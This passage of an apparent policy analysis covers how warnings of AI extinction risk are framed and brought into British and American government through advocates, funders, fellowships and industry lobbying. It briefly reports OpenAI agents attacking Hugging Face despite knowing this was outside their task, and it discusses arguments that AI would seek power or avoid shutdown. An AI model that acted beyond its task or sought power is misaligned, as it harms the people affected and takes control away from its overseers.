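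| Jobs and economic growth | The country may miss the gains, or workers may bear the costs | Economic ministries, employers and schools | Research funding, training, help for displaced workers |
| Present harms and rights | Systems already in use treat people unfairly | Regulators, courts and the people affected | Audits, bans on some uses, a right to appeal |

More facts won't necessarily settle which frame to use. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction rarely disagreed about the present. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The answers will become clear over time,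 but a government may have to act before then. Most of the guests were not officials, however, and some politicians who disagree about AI may also want different things.

### One forecast, opposite policies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page monograph *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He estimated that growing computing power and better algorithms each gave AI roughly a threefold boost every year, which together is about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He compared the previous four years of progress to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student, and thought another jump of that size could bring AGI by 2027. Millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research, fitting perhaps a decade of progress into a year.

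*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published ten months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, makes much the same forecast. Both place the automation of AI research at around the same time, warn that China could steal the results, and treat control of superintelligence as an unsolved problem. But Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States must stay ahead, because a comfortable lead would give it time to be careful. Kokotajlo's group described how the race itself could push people into disaster, and later proposed an agreement with China.

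The two sides disagree about whether a lead would improve safety and whether China would make and keep a deal. An official could accept every date in both documents and still not know which policy to choose.

Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought it would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. He presented this mainly as a prediction and compared the project to the Manhattan Project.

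Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended something similar. It urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put this first among its 32 recommendations, and all 12 members voted for the report. It wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and it wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill some orders first.

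The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner having influenced the commission, whose report covers events up to October 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, credits his "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea into the mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. The commissioners could therefore have heard of it elsewhere. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea himself, having argued that China's progress might take America by surprise. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner in the interview, which Axios condensed. The essay may have made the proposal sound less strange, but the shared comparison to the Manhattan Project and the five-month gap don't show that it caused the recommendation.

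The recommendation also left out much of Aschenbrenner's concern about control. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He acknowledged "risks along the way", but his answer was mainly about who should own AGI, not whether anyone could control it.

The case for a race also depended on evidence that China was racing. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). China's 2017 national AI plan did aim for world leadership in AI by 2030, but a country can try to lead the AI industry without trying to build AGI.

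The newsletter Hyperdimensional questions whether the atomic bomb project, which set out to make a handful of weapons, is a good model for building AGI. It concedes that Aschenbrenner's comparison is stronger on cost, since he expected data centres costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion.

People who share the rivalry frame can also want opposite things from government. In *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), Brian Babin, a Republican congressman, used the race with China to argue against government control of AI, while the commission had used it to argue for a vast government programme. A frame narrows the choice of policy, but an official's other beliefs, such as how far she trusts companies, also affect what she chooses.

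### The reply that China will win

Trump was already framing AI as a rivalry with China before the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. On 10 September he told reporters that America was leading China "by a pretty good period", according to Sanger and Volz. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, The Straits Times reported.

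House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "China will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also ruled out a moratorium and argued that AI companies could regulate themselves. He said they were free to slow down if they wanted to, according to insider.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

This is a serious objection to America stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that both countries keep. Vance had raised it the year before, when Douthat asked him about a pause. Suppose an official scores winning the race at 10, a joint slowdown at 6, losing at 0 and a loss of control at minus 100. If racing carries a 1 percent risk of losing control, then racing while China slows down is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, which is more than the 6 from slowing down together. At a 5 percent risk, racing is worth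 only 4.5, so she should prefer the agreement, provided she can check that China is keeping it.

The scores are invented, but they show that the rivalry frame leaves out the risk of losing control of AI. Johnson and Trump spoke as if the only way to lose was for China to win. That is reasonable for someone who puts the risk of losing control near zero, but harder to justify for someone who accepts even a modest risk.

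Johnson also applied this reply too broadly, using it against emergency regulation in general, even though a duty to report accidents would hardly slow American companies down. Trump's claim that America has a good lead weakens the reply further, because Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that America could be careful.

By 29 September House Speaker Mike Johnson was giving more weight to safety, but he still left AI companies to deal with the danger. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he spoke of balancing the benefits of AI, "our edge over China" and safe products, and argued that safety improves as innovation continues. The companies had just signed a voluntary accord promising internal controls and outside review, and he said Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

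### When a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how leaders turn an ordinary issue into an emergency, a process they called securitization. It starts when someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a species. The speaker claims that the threat justifies measures outside the normal rules of politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or limits on rights. The process succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim, which until then is only a "securitizing move".

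The theory is about how people treat a danger, so it can apply to real threats as well as exaggerated ones. Buzan and his colleagues thought a move was more likely to work if the speaker had authority and described both a point of no return and a way out.

Warnings of extinction from AI easily meet the first condition. Extinction is the largest possible threat to survival, and those warning of it include Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. *AI 2027* includes a point of no return, when the committee votes on whether to slow down. Some advocates also ask for exceptional measures. Sanders, for example, wants a ban on superintelligence.

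At least in Washington, the audience had not accepted the claim that AI could cause human extinction by early December 2026, so the claim was still a securitizing move. Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and members of Congress responded to the alarm of September 2026 with letters, briefings and ordinary bills. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, Congress took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, and only one senator voted against it.

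Rivalry with China has come closer to meeting the theory's criteria. Many members of both parties accept that it threatens national security, and a DX rating for AI supplies would be an exceptional measure in peacetime. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models might also count as exceptional, but the Commerce Department imposed them under an existing law and soon lifted them. The theory doesn't specify how unusual a measure must be or whose acceptance counts, so a looser reading could give a different answer.

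Persuading governments to treat AI as an emergency might not help those who worry about it. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because leaders who declare an emergency can avoid scrutiny. A government that secretly took over superintelligence to save the country might create the concentration of power that many forecasters also fear.

### Futures that officials take for granted

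Securitization is about moments of emergency. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society, was interested in assumptions that last much longer. She defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. Unlike a frame, which may last only as long as a speech, an imaginary becomes part of how institutions plan and spend.

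Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three such visions, using one text for each:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, wants governments to halt AI development or strictly control it, with an international "off switch".
- The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem, and wants governments to stay out of the way.
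- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, wants the communities that technology affects to help design it and to be able to refuse it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev object that such visions make AI's path look fixed and so narrow the range of policies that people consider. This objection applies more to Andreessen than to DAIR, which explicitly treats AI as something people can reject. It also applies to the reply about China, which rests on the assumption that somebody will build the most powerful AI and the only question is who.

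The comparison uses only one manifesto per group, so it can't show that officials share any of these visions. Government documents are better evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite work by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who read AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four treated AI as inevitable and disruptive. A government that has funded that future also has a reason to keep believing in it. Extinction doesn't fit Jasanoff's definition well, because nobody desires it and few institutions have built their plans around it.

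### When the public leads Congress

Schiff measured which frames people used. He collected about 4.9 million posts on Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He searched them for words that signal three frames: innovation, ethics and competition between countries.

Innovation was a common frame in Congress throughout. The ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half of the posts on AI, and the competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter. A post could use more than one frame.

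The public seemed to lead Congress on AI in general. In a week when public posting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. Posts about innovation rose 20 percent, but Schiff found no reliable effect for ethics or competition. Congress influenced the public far less, with effects of 1 to 3 percent.

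The estimated increase for ethics was 13 percent, but the data were too sparse to rule out chance, so a real effect could have gone undetected. The estimate for competition was only 4 percent. Schiff suggests that legislators may rely on military and foreign-policy experts on competition, which would explain how the framing of AI as a rivalry with China could spread through Congress without much public pressure.

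People who post with #AI are also not typical voters, and outside events may have moved both groups in the same week. Schiff did not measure the framing of AI as an extinction risk, and he notes that concern with AI safety has grown since. In September 2026, members of Congress took up the risk of extinction within days of a viral warning, but the warning came from an AI researcher.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

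In their reply to the pause letter of March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the best-known case that warnings about future AI distract from present harms. They said the letter ignored how companies were already exploiting workers and taking vast amounts of data, how synthetic media were spreading, and how a few people were gaining power over everyone else. They blamed these harms on the choices of people and companies, and argued that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from those choices and makes the products sound more impressive than they are.

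A *Nature* editorial that June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, added that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which helps technology companies. It said the image also lets executives and technologists dominate the debate. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project the following year gave some support to the claim about racing.

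Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

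Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction makes people worry less about immediate harms such as biased software.

Governments have limited time and money, so attention to one AI risk can take away from another. A committee with one free morning can't use it for a full session on superintelligence and another on facial recognition, and a regulator with funding for one post can't hire two people. Hoes and Gilardi measured how people felt after reading a few headlines, not what ministers scheduled or funded. They also didn't test the claim that talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility.

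Evidence from governments is mixed on whether one framing of AI risk crowds out another. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required companies to report on very large models and also addressed discrimination in housing and the courts. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This looks like one concern displacing another, but ministers cited national security and crime as the reasons, and the new name also dropped the word "safety". The critics may be right that one framing can crowd out another inside a government, but that framing isn't necessarily extinction.

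### Whether policy has outrun the arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that governments have taken an interest in extinction from AI without a strong enough argument for it. His evidence of that interest includes Sunak's summit, a donation of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

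Thorstad examines the argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He agrees that power is useful, but points out that this doesn't show an AI would do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting disaster must show that AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity for it.

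Thorstad finds the usual evidence too weak for that. Simple systems do sometimes learn the wrong goal. One program collected keys when it was supposed to open chests. But he replies that modern language models understand human values much better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also criticizes mathematical proofs that avoiding shutdown would serve most possible goals. That may well be true, but developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

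One reply is that a model's answer to a moral question is poor evidence of how it will act. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they knew this was outside their task. The attack was far from an attempt to disempower humanity, but it shows that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

A second reply is that governments don't need proof. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose version of the argument Thorstad uses, estimated the probability of each of its six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent by 2070. Thorstad mainly criticizes the third and fourth steps, that safe AI will be much harder to build than unsafe AI and that unsafe AI will seek power. If an official halves both probabilities, the total falls to about 1.3 percent, which is still higher than the probability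 of some disasters that many governments prepare for.

Thorstad could answer that these figures are guesses, and that multiplying a guessed probability by the end of the world can justify almost any policy. His examples also show attention more than action. A summit is a discussion, the donation was private, and the California bill never became law. How strong the argument needs to be depends on what a government plans to do. A duty to report dangerous incidents is a small burden and could be worthwhile even if the probability is 1 percent. A worldwide halt to AI development would be a far greater burden, so Thorstad's demand for a better argument is hard to dismiss in that case.

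## The advocates who carry AI risk into government

*AI 2027* left out recommendations for governments, but the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, offered its own on the day the scenario came out. The group's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) summarized the scenario and presented the group's proposals, chiefly that the federal government should audit the most advanced AI systems for national security risks. The group had sent that proposal to the Trump administration before the scenario was published.

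Kingdon expected advocates to work this way. He wrote that policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

### What a policy entrepreneur brings

A policy entrepreneur can be a politician, a civil servant, a campaigner or a researcher. Mintrom (2019), in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, quotes Kingdon's view that their defining characteristic is a willingness to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a future return. Kingdon thought the successful ones had three qualities:

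- A claim to a hearing, because they have expertise, speak for other people or hold a position of authority.
- Political connections, or skill at negotiating.
- Persistence, which he thought probably mattered most. Many people with expertise and connections give up after a few meetings.

Mintrom adds that nobody changes policy alone, so policy entrepreneurs need allies whose skills differ from their own. He also thinks an organization can count as a policy entrepreneur if it consistently trains staff who promote new policies.

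*Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, describes policy entrepreneurs as the people without whom Kingdon's three streams would not join. This is partly true by definition, because researchers tend to give the name to whoever joined the streams. Judging the influence of a person or a document requires asking what would have happened without them.

Unlike policy entrepreneurs, lobbyists represent clients, who pay them and decide what they ask for. Lobbyists also spend much of their time trying to stop policy changes, while entrepreneurs usually want to bring one about.

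In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on epistemic communities, Haas (1992) defined them as networks of professionals with recognized expertise in a field. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas argued that these groups gain influence when officials are uncertain. In the 1980s, for example, governments that heard about damage to the ozone layer could not work out their own interests until someone explained the chemistry.

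An advocacy coalition is broader. The textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* gives Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's definition, which includes officials, interest group leaders and researchers who share "basic values, causal assumptions, and problem perceptions" and coordinate their work over time. A coalition normally competes with at least one other.

| Label | Best example in AI policy | How well it fits |
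|---|---|---|
| Policy entrepreneur | ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators on extinction risk | Well: it has invested years in one problem and drafts proposals |
| Lobbyist | The registered lobbyists of OpenAI, Google and Meta | Well |
| Epistemic community | Researchers who work on AI safety | Partly: they agree with one another more than with the rest of their field |
| Advocacy coalition | The funders, think tanks, staff and legislators who worry about catastrophe | Fairly well, though some members barely coordinate |

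*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's idea to AI researchers in general, who it said had access to top decision makers in companies and government. It compared them with the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. On extinction, however, AI researchers lack the shared causal beliefs that Haas required. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same line of work, yet they would give a minister opposite answers about the danger. Safety researchers agree more, but partly because people who doubt the danger seldom choose that career.

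The three camps that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared look like rival coalitions, though in 2025 the camp that wants faster AI development had few formal organizations. It has since gained several with large budgets.

### Britain in 2023

In the spring of 2023, the British government had no body devoted to catastrophic AI risk. By November, it had founded a safety institute and hosted the first global summit on the subject. Three men were largely responsible for these changes, helped by unusually favorable circumstances.

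Ministers began acting on AI before any of these advocates had written publicly about it that year. In March they promised a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT), and in April they gave it £100 million. Its main purpose was to build British capability and spread AI through the economy and public services. ChatGPT's success is enough to explain the decision.

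On 13 April Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that a handful of companies were racing towards "God-like AI" with too little oversight. He thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments pay attention. Hogarth was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he invested in AI and, as Tech Monitor notes, had co-written an annual report on the state of the field since 2018. Ministers had already announced the taskforce when his essay appeared, and the £100 million followed only eleven days later, too soon for the essay to have been the cause.

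In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, shortly before they signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. No British official arranged the statement, but it made the subject much easier to raise.

Sunak then made AI safety his own cause. On a visit to Washington in early June, he announced that Britain would host the summit. According to IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research*, he said that Britain owed it to "our children and our grandchildren" to develop AI safely. He had studied at Stanford and liked the company of technologists. He also had political reasons: he was far behind in the polls and wanted to show that Britain could still lead after leaving the EU. DeepMind's presence in London made that claim plausible. Another prime minister with the same opportunity might have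 been less interested.

Later in June the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* now put safety research first, although it also promised to seize AI's "extraordinary opportunities". It described the taskforce as modelled on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, which was also led by an investor from outside government. Ministers therefore already knew how to fund an outsider and let him make decisions quickly. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023), and agreed to sell his AI investments.

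Hogarth's personal influence was clearest in how he ran the taskforce, since another chair might have spent its money on a British rival to ChatGPT. He immediately appealed for safety researchers to join him, and *UK Foundation Model Task Force*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, passed the appeal on. "We have £100m to spend on AI safety," he wrote, a much narrower description than ministers had given in April. He recruited specialists who could test models, and the taskforce soon changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce.

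Matt Clifford ran a company that helps people found start-ups and chaired the government's new agency for ambitious research. Months before ChatGPT's release, an OpenAI board member had shown him a demonstration, and its fluent dialogue between God and the Pope astounded him. In August Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, an experienced official, to prepare the summit, which meant persuading governments and companies to attend and agree on a text. In this role Clifford was what the IPPA, an association of policy scholars, calls a broker, someone who seeks agreement between opponents, rather than an entrepreneur, who leads a coalition.

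The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had announced the week before that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. The taskforce became that institute, with Hogarth as chair. Haas would have considered this the most important step, because he argued that experts who win a permanent place in a bureaucracy can keep influencing policy after the original excitement has passed.

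Most of this was easy for Sunak. A prime minister can found an institute and host a summit without new legislation, and £100 million was less than a hundredth of 1 percent of annual government spending. He also said in October that Britain wouldn't rush to regulate. The government would probably still have set up a taskforce without Hogarth, but one less focused on safety. The 2023 summit probably wouldn't have happened without Sunak's interest, and there might have been no taskforce or summit without ChatGPT and the warnings in May.

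Clifford's access outlasted the government he had first advised. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Keir Starmer, who became prime minister in July 2024, spoke privately with him, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Tony Blair, and then told ministers to be optimistic about AI. Blair's institute had claimed that AI could save the government £37 billion a year, and the technology secretary called it a "£45bn jackpot". Clifford later wrote Labour's plan for getting more out of AI. An adviser who can help with both risk and growth will stay useful when politicians shift their attention from one to the other, but risk may still drop off their agenda.

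### Funders and fellows in Washington

American advocates had to work through many more offices. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the effort. It has close ties to effective altruism and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico described the network in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical training to work in government for a year or two. More than a dozen AI fellows were then working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning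 a system of AI licences, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not draft laws that might benefit their funders, or work on subjects in which those funders have policy interests. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

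Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their beliefs about AI or direct them to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it also valued a range of views. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. This is a better response to the charge of greed than to the charge of having an agenda.

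Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarized the story as a group "covertly" wielding influence. That overstates the secrecy, because Horizon's website carried the fellows' biographies and Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first 15. But a lobbyist who visited one of those offices might well not have known who paid the fellow they were meeting.

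The fellows met a need for expertise. Zwetsloot said that offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* described Horizon's purpose in similar terms. AI companies also helped meet this need, with five of them providing about 35 percent of the money for a separate AI fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

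A fellow who spends a year in a Senate office has far more opportunity to influence a senator than someone who gives a 15-minute briefing, but there is little evidence of how the fellows used that opportunity. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow had helped with the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said Young's fellow had little to do with AI, and a Commerce Committee aide said theirs had worked mostly on a law about computer chips.

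Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, fits Kingdon's description better than any of the fellows. In April 2023 he wrote a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and told colleagues elsewhere that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study AI risks, though it denied that funders influence its recommendations. In September he testified to a Senate panel, and Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

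Alstott had expertise, connections and a finished proposal, and that same month Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences. But Sam Altman had already asked a Senate subcommittee for licences at a televised hearing in May. The senators could have got the idea from either man, and Congress never passed their framework.

### Insiders who speak out and legislators who specialize

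Former employees of AI companies have a credibility that think tanks lack, because they know what the companies do in private and often give up something valuable to talk about it. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the requirement.

Senators questioned leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, in July 2023, although the communications adviser Sam Silverman told Hindustan Times after Jacob Coxon's resignation that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Coxon offered recent experience inside two of the companies. He was not strictly a whistleblower, because his main message was a judgment about where AI was heading rather than a disclosure of wrongdoing. Kokotajlo came closer to being a policy entrepreneur, since he brought requests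 as well as forecasts to his Senate hearing.

American law gives these people little protection. In December 2024, a Washington advocate met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, according to a post García Martínez quotes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025. The committee had not taken it up for amendment by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast.

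Obernolte, a Republican, has a master's degree in AI and made video games before entering politics. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, studied computer science. They ran the House's 24-member AI task force together, and in April 2026 they introduced a bill that would combine more than 20 earlier proposals. Colleagues tend to defer to members like these, who, unlike outside advocates, can introduce bills themselves.

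Lieu also shows that a specialist who worries about AI won't necessarily support every bill about it. In 2023 he said that the most advanced systems "freaked" him out, and he signed the statement on extinction. A year later he told Politico that being scared was not enough and that he would need to know exactly what harm a law was supposed to stop, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others were lobbying against special rules for frontier AI. Lobbyists may have influenced his doubts, but his question was reasonable. The attack on Hugging Face partly answered it, and he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act afterward, in July 2026.

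In November 2026 House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their House leadership. As chair, he will help decide what the House discusses.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI approached legislators one at a time. It began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and about three staff did most of the British work. They asked for a meeting, explained why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and invited the politician to support a public statement. Politicians who support it call for binding British rules on the most powerful AI and agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. The statement also cites the experts who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

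Between September 2024 and February 2026, Leticia García Martínez held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and in 126 of them she spoke to the politician, not just to staff. MPs made up 42 percent, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent.

ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* estimates that 80 to 85 percent of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, and an MP's three to five staff have little time to read research papers. Several MPs and aides warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 politicians signed.

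One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since mentioned practical steps much earlier in conversations.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the statement had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. Among politicians who had a meeting and had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5 percent signed afterward. ControlAI also gives the public an easy way to email their MPs, but lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to more than 10,000 such emails.

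They rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British history, and declare a possible conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. But their own figures show that ControlAI gained support more slowly than a campaign for a referendum on the EU, which signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, compared with roughly 46 in 16 months for ControlAI. They reply, fairly, that many MPs already wanted a referendum, whereas hardly any had heard of superintelligence.

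García Martínez writes that support began to spread by itself after 40 or 50 signatures and that the message now travels "faster and faster". The number of debates supports her claim, but signing slowed. ControlAI gained about eight signatures a month before passing 100 in December 2025, and at most about five a month from then until May.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. This is strong evidence that ControlAI influenced what some MPs proposed, but the House had not yet considered the amendment as of early May.

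The supporters don't all want the same thing either. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament. She wants the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat, but she also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI and called for serious investment in British systems. García Martínez wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. A coalition can collect signatures despite these differences, but they will matter more if ministers ever ask it what to put in a bill.

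Ministers hear far more from industry than from AI safety campaigners. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, they recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies, by lgonza's count, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department, ministers had almost nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. The meetings covered subjects from data centres to copyright, so the total doesn't measure how often companies argued against safety rules. The imbalance does show why a campaign can dominate a House of Lords debate and still have little access to the ministers who make the decisions.

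### AI companies on both sides

AI companies spend far more on influence than the groups that worry about them. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a post that García Martínez cites, though some of those lobbyists worked on issues unrelated to AI.

Companies and their investors also spend money on elections. In the United States, a super PAC may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a network of such groups whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network started with more than $100 million and aims to defeat candidates who support the strictest rules, according to *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*, an extract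 from Politico Magazine.

One target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter, cites election filings in which one of the network's groups reported spending more than $4.4 million against him. The advertisements used his past work for Palantir to attack him over immigration enforcement, not AI. Other politicians could still conclude that supporting such a law might draw similar spending against them.

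President Trump's allies wanted money that would serve only his agenda, so Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser, set up a separate $100 million campaign, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that the industry's groups have mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and have sometimes cancelled each other out, so their spending may have frightened politicians more than it changed election results.

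OpenAI has argued for regulation while its president funds efforts to defeat some of the people who write it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, spent the year lobbying state by state because Congress was deadlocked. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stricter rules, was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that required outside audits.

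On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the window was open "for now" and that OpenAI intended to use it. He asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules, including independent testing and reports of serious incidents, before it adjourned. He also said companies should slow down if they could not otherwise meet safety standards.

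Lehane did what Kingdon says entrepreneurs do and had a finished plan ready when politicians became alarmed. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and said the company had changed its position because of recent jumps in AI's abilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them. A better test of his sincerity would be whether OpenAI supports a strict bill while its support could still decide the vote.

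### The capture objection

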